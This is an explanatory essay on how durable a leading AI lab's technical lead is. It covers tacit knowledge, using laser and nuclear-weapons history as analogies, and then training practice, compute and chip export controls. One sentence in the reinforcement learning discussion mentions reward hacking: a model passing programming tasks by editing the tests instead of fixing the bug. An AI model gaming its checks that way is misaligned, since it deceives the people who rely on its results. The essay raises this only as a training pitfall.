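# Can outsiders reproduce a leading AI lab's technology? Hardware, tacit knowledge and the durability of a technical lead

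## What a rival would have to reproduce

A leading AI lab is one whose best system can do things that no other lab's system can yet do. Its lead lasts until an outsider builds an equally capable system. The length of that lead affects how many companies and governments will have the most capable AI at any one time, and whether a leader could slow down without losing its lead. An outsider might struggle to catch up because it cannot get the necessary hardware or because it lacks experience that only the builders have.

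Meta is a useful case because it does not lack money. On 12 October 2026 it launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called them an important test of the company's investments in AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the new class of models, Muse Wonder, "brings us to the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Even if Meta's claim is right, the frontier soon moved. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

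Suppose Meta, or another outsider with as much money, now wants a model as good as Fable 5.2. What it would need depends on how such a model is made.

### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

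Most of the computation goes into pretraining. The developers run text through the model, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pretraining mixture of 6 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. A shorter "midtraining" stage then concentrates on material such as mathematics and code, and another short stage gets the model used to long documents. The institute prepared separate pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens for these two stages, respectively.

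Next, the developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and then they apply reinforcement learning. The model answers a set of questions, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as J(θ) = E[r(o)], the expected reward r for an output o when a model with weights θ answers questions from a given set. The difficult part is the reward, which can come from a second model that developers train on pairs of answers ranked by people, or from a rule that checks the answer against a known correct one.

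*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the model's developers used a rule instead of training a reward model. A program could check the answer to every training prompt unambiguously, and noise from a reward model might have swamped the signal. The developers ran this stage twice, starting from two different fine-tuned versions and using harder mathematics in one of the runs, and they adjusted a published algorithm themselves.

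Developers make small decisions like these throughout the process, such as how much code to include with the prose, when to change the mixture, and whether a sudden jump in the error is a bug or will pass. They can settle few of these from theory, so they run trials, usually on small models first. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and experiment compute is the share used for trials and failed runs rather than the final run. Someone who studies the finished model may work out some of the choices that succeeded, but will find almost no trace of those the lab tried and dropped.

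### What the leader has at the end

The Allen Institute released so much of its first OLMo model that the release is a useful inventory of what a rival would have to reproduce. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, the final weights, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved every 1,000 steps), the complete log of measurements from the run, the full pretraining corpus, and tools for reconstructing the order in which the model saw the data.

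A commercial leader has the same kinds of things and keeps nearly all of them private. TecAdmin lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026, all of which customers can use only through a company's servers. None is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. AI researchers used to share their work routinely. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023) studies early cases in which researchers departed from that habit out of concern about harm. They released the language model GPT-2 in stages, with the more capable versions later, and let outsiders use its successor, GPT-3, through a platform.

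The leader has its weights, code, data and recipes (the settings, proportions and order of every stage). It also has its chips and the people who did the work, neither of which a rival could download.

### Four things a rival may attempt

"Reproducing" a leader's technology can mean several different projects, and they need different things.

- Copying the weights means obtaining the file itself, by theft or, for an open-weight model, by download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on enough chips, with none of the skill that went into training it. The copier gets one model and no ability to make the next.
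- Replication means training a new model from scratch to the same design and about the same performance.
- Matching means reaching the same abilities by any route, whatever the design.
- Overtaking means reaching abilities that the leader does not have, so there is no existing model to aim at.

A barrier to one of these may not block another. Good security stops copying but doesn't prevent a rival from matching the model's abilities. If the leader hides its recipe, a rival cannot replicate the model or even tell whether it has done so, but a rival that only wants the same abilities doesn't need to. A shortage of chips prevents replication but may still allow copying, because running a model for a modest number of users takes far less compute than training it.

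Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, shows why the difference between matching and replication matters. A follower (a lab that tries to match what a leader has already shown to be possible) can do it without the leader's weights, data or recipe, using answers from the leader's model that a paying customer can collect. Distillation is therefore a possible route to matching, but hardly one to replication.

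Meta claimed in October to have matched its rivals' performance. We can't infer from this whether Wonder resembles ChatGPT or Claude internally. Likewise, if nobody has replicated a model, that is only weak evidence that nobody can match it.

### Secrets and tacit knowledge

The staff are the hardest asset to describe, because what matters is their knowledge, and some of it isn't written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge-sharing in organisations, takes this as its starting point.

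The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, define tacit knowledge more sharply by contrasting it with explicit knowledge. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the argument in *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put completely into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents convey it poorly. MacKenzie and Spinardi's example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which parents don't teach with written instructions.

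A secret, unlike tacit knowledge, is something its holders could write down for others to use but choose to withhold. The proportions of a training mixture are a secret, and so is the number of weights in a model if the lab does not disclose it. A lab's know-how consists of its secrets and its tacit knowledge. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, because in both cases they don't know how the technology works.

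A leak could give a rival a lab's secrets without the tacit knowledge needed to use them. Suppose that an employee sends a rival the full written recipe for Fable 5.2. The recipe might include an instruction to go back to an earlier checkpoint if training becomes unstable, but the reader must still recognise the kind of instability that matters. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and fit them to real conditions, and that no set of instructions can be complete. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that even the Soviet atomic bomb, which began from stolen American plans, owed more to reinvention than to copying.

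This shows that something is missing from the leaked document, but not how much. A rival that trains large models of its own already has tacit knowledge, and may need only a little of the leader's. MacKenzie and his co-author likewise concede that, in their own field, the relevant skills can come from neighbouring technologies as well as from earlier weapons programmes. They also observe that people who recover a lost skill often cannot tell whether they have the old skill or a new one that does the same job, a difference that need not matter to a follower that wants to match the leader.

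### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Some tacit knowledge is harder to explain than the rest. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, divides it into three kinds according to what makes it hard to explain. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these three kinds to the problem of rebuilding working code from a published AI paper.

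Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it. Someone could state it but has not, perhaps because it never occurred to them that a listener would need it. In an AI paper, it includes any component that the researchers took from earlier work and did not describe because they assumed readers knew it. Li and colleagues count a decision as relational if the paper alone does not settle it but the papers it cites and their code do. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example from outside AI. Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before finding that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands had unbalanced them. They had plenty of information about centrifuges, but they learned only from these failures that assemblers should wear gloves, which someone could have told them in two words.

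Somatic tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, belongs to the body. The Chicago Reference description of his book gives balancing on a bicycle as the example. Li and colleagues use the word more loosely, for decisions that a developer can make only by running the code and watching what happens, such as judging from the training log whether an implementation is correct. This skill isn't bodily, but people still learn it by doing, so a follower needs time and experiment compute to acquire it.

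Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community. In AI, Li and colleagues point to standard ways of preparing data and training tricks that everyone in an area uses but no single paper explains. A newcomer can infer them only from many implementations. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge but not, as far as anyone can now foresee, the collective kind.

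Li and colleagues' definition of tacit knowledge fits open research better than it fits a closed lab. They define it as whatever researchers can recover once they have the cited code, the results of their own attempt, and the wider community's code. A frontier lab's rivals don't have its code, and a convention used only inside one company may leave no public examples to infer it from.

The boundary of the relational category is also unclear, and *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) disputes both its definition and its name. Collins includes deliberate secrets in the category, along with things that nobody thought to mention. For rivalry between labs, it is better to exclude the secrets, because a leak transfers them at once but will still lack what nobody thought to mention.

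Collins adds that all the kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who lacks them, and that they mostly occur together. An outsider whose training run fails cannot tell whether it lacks a withheld number, an unmentioned detail or a year of practice. The usual remedy is contact with someone who knows, which is why hiring matters so much. One engineer can bring a good deal of relational and somatic knowledge, but it is less clear whether one engineer can bring what a whole team knows collectively. Even the leading lab may not have a complete record of what it knows. *Hivemind* cites the reasons behind design decisions and the memory of past failures as typical of what workplaces never record, often because staff are too busy or do not know who would need it.

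### Two claims about hardware

"They don't have the hardware" can mean either of two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One claim is that advanced AI needs specialised hardware, including both the chips and the networks that connect them. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and specialised chips do many of these multiplications at once. The networks are needed because a large model does not fit on one chip. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia A100, a leading chip of that period, holds at most 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes five chips. Training takes many more, all constantly exchanging results. If this claim is right, whoever controls the supply of such chips and networks can shut a rival out altogether.

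Or it can mean that advanced AI needs more chips than the rival can get, even if the right kind is on open sale. Here the obstacle is a matter of degree. The length of a training run is roughly

time = C ÷ (N × s × u)

where C is the compute that the run needs, N the number of chips, s the top speed of one chip, and u the fraction of that speed that the developers achieve in practice. With a tenth of the chips, and all else equal, a run of three months takes two and a half years. The rival can still train the model. It just arrives when the model no longer matters much.

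A university with ten excellent chips faces the second obstacle but not the first. A company as rich as Meta can partly overcome a shortage by spending more, but it cannot buy a chip that nobody will sell it. Hardware and know-how also overlap, because the u in the formula depends on keeping thousands of chips busy, which engineers learn by doing.

### When a lead is defensible

A technical lead is the time, usually given in months, between one lab's best system reaching a level of ability and a rival's system matching it. If the leader reaches ability level a at time L(a) and the follower reaches it at time F(a), the lead at that level is F(a) − L(a).

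Whether two labs are equal can depend on the settings at which their models are compared, and a lab that only matches another on ability can still be well ahead on cost. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, looked at the index on which the firm Artificial Analysis scores models. Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting, but one setting lower the top models were tied at 62, so whether OpenAI trailed Anthropic that month depended on the setting. He also noted that in most of the graphs OpenAI had chosen to publish, the two companies' models reached similar top scores, but OpenAI's did so at a much lower price.

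A lead is defensible if it persists even when rivals know about it and spend money and effort trying to close it. Many leads last only because nobody has tried hard to close them yet, and those don't count. A lead can be defensible even if rivals eventually match every model. If a follower matches each model six months late, and the leader always has a better one by then, the lead stays at six months. The leader needs an obstacle on every practical route to matching its models, including distillation and hiring, and one that rivals can't erode faster than the leader renews it.

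People disagree about what, if anything, keeps rivals from reproducing a leading lab's technology. Some think experience protects the leader, and expect a rival with the same chips and published papers to spend years relearning what the leader's staff can already do. Others think hardware matters more, and expect a competent team to work out the methods soon enough and to fail only if it lacks chips. Still others expect neither advantage to last long, because ideas spread, staff change jobs, chips get cheaper, and rivals can see from a working model what is possible.

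## The view that experience protects the leader

The argument that experience protects the leader rests on the claim that builders learn much of what they know only by building. Nobody has tested this directly on a frontier AI lab, because no such lab has given a rival its full recipe and let sociologists study the rival's attempt to use it. The best-documented cases come from physics.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

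In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to build a new carbon dioxide laser. Earlier gas lasers ran at low pressure, because an electric discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube rather than along it. It had the laser working in early 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. Neither money nor hardware was much of an obstacle to building one. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory already had most of them. Someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days.

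In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Even then, their first attempts often failed, and they went back with more questions.

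Some of this was ordinary secrecy, which a leak would have overcome. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

A leak would not have helped where the source laboratory itself didn't know what mattered. The success of one laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant, and a Canadian visitor noticed this only because of what he had built before. In another case, a source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One recipient found the machining impossible, but a second laboratory filed its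 electrodes roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. One British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Nobody could pass the skill on secondhand, either. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

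Collins says the field was probably unusually suitable for his argument, since it was so new that nobody had learned the relevant skills as a student, and he doesn't claim that no one could ever build the laser from published accounts alone. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more complicated version of the laser. By the time he wrote, two or three firms were selling the device. The study is strong evidence that contact with a successful builder saves time, but the saving seems to have been months rather than decades.

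### What Los Alamos underestimated

Most states that wanted an atomic bomb could not simply give up, as laser builders could, and some of them had the plans. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore a better test of what determined followers can do.

MacKenzie and Spinardi start with the Americans, who had nobody to copy. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already knew that bringing enough uranium or plutonium together quickly enough would start a chain reaction. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join, because he expected the rest to be easy once the material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three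 years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Most of the problems the planners failed to foresee were in engineering. They expected to buy a gun from the military that would fire one piece of material into another, but no existing gun was both fast enough and suitable for a bomber, so they had to design their own. They then learned that plutonium from reactors would react too early in a gun, so they turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Staff had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off almost simultaneously, with a precision that no earlier use had required.

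Not all of this was tacit knowledge. A rate explains the problem with reactor plutonium, and anyone can look it up once it has been measured. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the historical record doesn't cleanly separate tacit from explicit knowledge, and that some of what was missing may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. By then the laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a design would behave, but the designers didn't trust the programs on their own. One said that they explained 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only 50 percent. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield counted as "pretty good". The designers supplemented the programs with what they called judgment, a feel for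 which parts of a calculation to believe and which small changes would matter. A new designer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful. One man tried to set all this down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". In the late 1980s the United States had somewhere between fifty and seventy designers with full experience.

These people had a motive to stress their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing can maintain their skill is a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

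### How followers fared with the plans in hand

Later programmes were not much quicker than the first, even when they had help, which suggests that documents did not carry most of the necessary knowledge.

| Programme | Began | First test | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, from a spy |
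| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Training and some equipment from the Soviet Union, and shredded but legible notes on implosion |

The dates alone are not enough to establish how much of each delay was due to missing know-how. A follower also had to produce the plutonium or uranium, and the Soviet Union was doing so in a country devastated by the war. Britain had less money than the United States, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, so its five years should not be put down entirely to missing know-how.

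The work the staff did in those years is more informative. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was asked why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite having the stolen description. The British veterans of Los Alamos could clearly list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. They could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also planned to copy the American bomb but changed the design at its core, partly because they wanted to finish assembling it in flight.

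Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme is the closest parallel to the leaked recipe in the previous section. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master implosion. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". This account comes from officials describing a covert programme, so it deserves less confidence than the British and Soviet histories.

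Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds a case from the United States. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory that opened in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the bomb stayed up. Dennis treats the failures as a sign of missing tacit knowledge, which is partly right. But Livermore had also deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and used an untried material. Because it was trying to overtake Los Alamos rather than replicate its work, one should expect more failures whatever its staff knew.

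The overseas programmes, by contrast, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view. The followers had to relearn a great deal, but they did so without a series of failed bombs. Dennis is about right to conclude that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". Followers also know for certain that a bomb is possible, which the Americans did not in 1943.

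### Losing a skill, and a design from the library

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design depends on skills that pass from person to person, and everyone stops designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skills will die with their holders. Textbooks of nuclear physics would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it. The world would then have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, in a sense they call important but qualified. But in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, they say that nothing they found rules out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

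The United States has since provided a small test of the idea. When it needed more of a classified material called Fogbank for an ageing warhead, the old plant was gone. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers took years to recover it. According to an account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), the original product had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. The case shows that a skill can disappear within a generation, even in a rich organisation with good reason to keep it, and that a determined successor can recover it.

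Later writers put less weight on skill alone. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it. This seems to fit the record better. Britain's difficulties, for example, came from shortages of plutonium and skilled staff as well as from gaps in the staff's knowledge.

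The best evidence against this view is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967. The name refers to whichever country might next acquire the bomb. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory hired young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience, denied them classified information, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive. The physicists chose an implosion design over the simpler gun-type design. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

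This is strong evidence against the idea that only experienced people can design a basic bomb. The usual reply is that a design is not a working bomb, and the details of the experiment support it. The physicists never cast an explosive or melted any plutonium. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and Livermore's weapons experts worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists got reliable data without learning how to collect it. In Britain and the Soviet Union, most of the trouble came in the practical work that the experiment left out.

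A follower may find it much easier to reconstruct the know-how needed to design something than the know-how needed to make it. Whether this protects an AI lab depends on how much of its work resembles casting explosives rather than designing on paper.

### What AI developers learn by doing

Much of an AI developer's practical skill lies in handling training runs that go wrong. When the error suddenly jumps, the developer has to decide whether to wait for it to come down or restart from an earlier point in the run, and if restarting, how far back to go and what to change. Waiting too long wastes computing time on thousands of chips.

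Settings that work on a small model may also fail on a large one. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. Training is slow if it is too low, and the error grows out of control if it is too high. The best value usually shifts as the model grows, and trying ten values at full size would take too much compute. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, turned part of the craft of choosing it into a formula. They found a way to set up a model so that the best learning rate stays roughly constant as its layers get wider. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings on one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 percent of the compute of one full pretraining run.

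Developers learn which training data works by trying it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) reports that training on scientific papers from a large public archive brought no notable improvement on the mathematical tests used, and sometimes made results worse, even though papers full of mathematics look like ideal material for teaching a model mathematics. What works may change with the size of the model or the rest of the data mixture.

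The difficulty of a reinforcement learning task has to suit the model, and it has to rise as the model improves. If the model always succeeds at a task, or always fails, its attempts all get the same score and it learns nothing from comparing them. The checker that scores the attempts also has to be hard to fool. If a model can pass a programming task by editing the test instead of fixing the bug, training will teach it to edit the test. People who have built many such tasks know where to look for loopholes, though I suspect much of this knowledge could go into a checklist.

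Chips fail often enough that keeping them running is a skill too. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 chips. Almost four in five came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training speed also varied by one or two percent over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

Deciding which experiment to run next is the part of AI research that most resembles the weapons designers' judgment. A Livermore designer told an anthropologist that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test. AI labs likewise have more ideas than they can try at large scale, and a researcher who guesses well saves a great deal of compute. Nobody has a good measure of how much better the best researchers are at this, so the value of their judgment is easier to exaggerate and harder to dismiss than that of any other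 kind of know-how.

### The OPT-175B logbook

Outsiders rarely see this work in progress, but Meta released a logbook with OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3 that Meta's researchers trained over about two months from November 2021. The logbook contains more than a hundred pages of notes by the engineers on duty. It shows what a capable, well-funded team still had to learn for itself after OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3.

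Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures during a run on 992 chips forced at least 35 manual restarts and led the team to swap out more than 100 machines. At each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint.

The error also diverged repeatedly. The team found that it could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but it had to work out which checkpoint to use. Engineers noticed that when the error diverged, a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero tended to collapse, and the values coming out of the model's last layer tended to shoot up. So they looked for a checkpoint at which the scaling factor had not collapsed and after which those values would shrink. They also switched to a simpler training algorithm mid-run,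 but progress stalled and they switched back.

Recognising the right checkpoint is the kind of skill a leaked recipe would not convey. But the Meta team learned it within a single run, which took a couple of months and around a thousand chips, and then wrote much of it down. A run of that size is expensive for a university, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier can easily afford it.

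The later Meta figures suggest that software can take over some of this skill. In the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, with over ten times as many chips, staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times, and software handled the other interruptions. The two papers count interventions differently, so the comparison is rough, but the direction is clear. Dennis describes the same change in biology. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Once a skill is built into a machine or a program, a follower may be able to obtain it without the experience.

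### How good is the analogy?

AI differs from lasers and bombs in ways that mostly help the follower. Two copies of a program are identical, whereas the weapons laboratories worried that two bombs built to the same design might differ because materials and machinists had changed. AI developers can also record any number inside a model at any step, but bomb designers can't put instruments where they would most like them inside an exploding bomb. And a trial on a small model may take only hours, while the Americans could run only a limited number of nuclear tests.

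Even exact copies can fail, though, because the system around them changes. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes an example. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 384 chips. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than the team's previous, smaller model had at the same stage. The engineers had reused components they trusted. One difference was that they now split the model's large tables of numbers across several chips. Each chip should have started with different random numbers, but a bug gave them all the same ones. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch.

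Small trials can mislead as well, since some faults appear only at scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, describes one such fault in *Kimi K2* (2025). It wanted to use a training algorithm that learned more from each token than the usual one. In a medium-sized trial, the attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable. The developers added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score passes 100. They then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the error.

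Full-size training runs are the closest thing in AI to nuclear tests because they are expensive, each lab does few of them, and hardly anyone repeats one just to find out why it went well. A lab that has done several at the largest scale has seen problems that its followers have not. This is the best remaining argument for the experience view in AI, but it applies much more strongly to overtaking the leader than to matching what the leader has already done. By the time a follower attempts a run of a given size, it may have better chips and software than the leader had, and someone may have published solutions to the problems the leader faced.

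### What a playbook can and cannot pass on

Moonshot's rule fits in a few lines, and any competent team can now use it. Meta's engineers had to watch for trouble and react to it in 2021, but developers who adopt the rule may never encounter that particular problem. The rule therefore makes some tacit knowledge unnecessary, which goes further than writing it down.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which Western physicists repeated only after about twenty years. Contact between the scientists mattered a great deal, but Collins also suggested that reports could aid replication by including slightly more information. Hugging Face's playbook adds much more, including failed ideas, slow storage, misleading trials and the order in which the team made its decisions. A normal paper would leave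 most of this out.

Still, the playbook covers a model far smaller than any frontier model. The labs that run the largest jobs have commercial reasons to keep their fixes private, much as the Canadian laser builders did. Even a team willing to share everything can only describe what it understood. If a run succeeded because of a property of the data that nobody noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank, it won't be in any playbook. Nor can anyone tell from a list of past incidents which new idea is worth testing in the next large experiment. A follower can try to fill these gaps by hiring someone who has worked on such runs, or perhaps by using AI agents to recover missing details.

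Otherwise the follower has to run the experiments itself. The SmolLM3 team began with its own earlier models, open-source code and many published recipes, yet its trials and debugging still used more than half as much chip time as the final run. Such experiments take substantial chip time and weeks of work, but a follower with plenty of chips can run them.

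## The view that hardware protects the leader

A follower without enough chips cannot run those experiments, however good its staff are. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview quoted by TIME that money "has never been the problem" for his company, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. A lab subject to such bans may have too few chips, or chips of the wrong kind.

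### How many chips a training run takes

Developers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, and for those models the rule counts only the weights used.

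A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022. Then 10,000 chips finish in about 17 days, a thousand in about 174 days, and a hundred in nearly five years.

These figures cover only the final run, but labs spend most of their compute on experiments. A lab with a tenth of the chips also waits ten times as long for each large experiment, and it often can't choose the next one until it has seen the result.

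The calculation also assumes that the chips are kept busy, which depends on the links between them. If the developers spread each copy of the model over 32 chips, their 10,000 chips hold about 310 copies, which together process a batch of 16 million tokens in 2.4 seconds. Before the next batch, the copies have to pool their adjustments to the weights, and each chip must send about 12.5 gigabytes. This takes a quarter of a second over the links in a modern training cluster, which run at 400 gigabits per second, but 100 seconds over an office network at one gigabit per second. On the office network, the 17-day run would take two years with the same chips.

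Good engineers can recover some of the performance lost to slow links between chips. When the United States first restricted chip exports to China in 2022, one criterion was the speed of a chip's links, so Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with links less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes how the engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between them. In 2023, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the United States tightened its rules to stop sales of chips designed to fall just below the limits.

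### How large the gap is

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by an even wider margin, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. These comparisons measure spending, so the gap in FLOP could be larger or smaller, depending on what each lab pays for compute. MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups with far fewer resources than Alibaba or ByteDance.

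In a podcast episode late in 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, estimated that companies in the United States can use roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as companies in China. Nobody has a full inventory of either country's chips, least of all the smuggled ones. The same episode gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 for the computing power that each country makes. The gap in usable computing power is smaller because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips, which are likely to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

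The lead that goes with these ratios is short. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Researchers cited in an 80,000 Hours episode estimate that the gap should be about 13 months based on computing power alone, and the episode attributes the difference to distillation. Even without distillation, on this estimate, sixteen times the compute would be worth about a year, so the leader would still have to keep working to stay ahead.

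Neither comparison is much use for judging a rival like Meta, which can buy the same chips as OpenAI. Between American companies, hardware mostly protects whoever ordered first, because the others have to wait for their chips. Amazon has said that it won't have enough computing power to meet its cloud customers' demand in 2026 or 2027.

### Can labs train frontier models without Nvidia?

Leading American labs already train on chips other than Nvidia's. If frontier training required Nvidia's chips, one supplier could decide who was able to compete. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says the company trained those models on its own chips, TPUs, in groups of 8,960 spread over more than one data centre. Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to build and run Claude.

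The record of Huawei's Ascend chips is more mixed. Huawei researchers reported in April 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the rule above, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice as much as the worked example. So Ascend chips can support a large run, at least when the company that designed them does the training.

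DeepSeek had less success. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities, but had repeated trouble with unstable chips, slow links and weak software. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they did not get a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. In January 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips, but that was a much smaller job than training a frontier language model.

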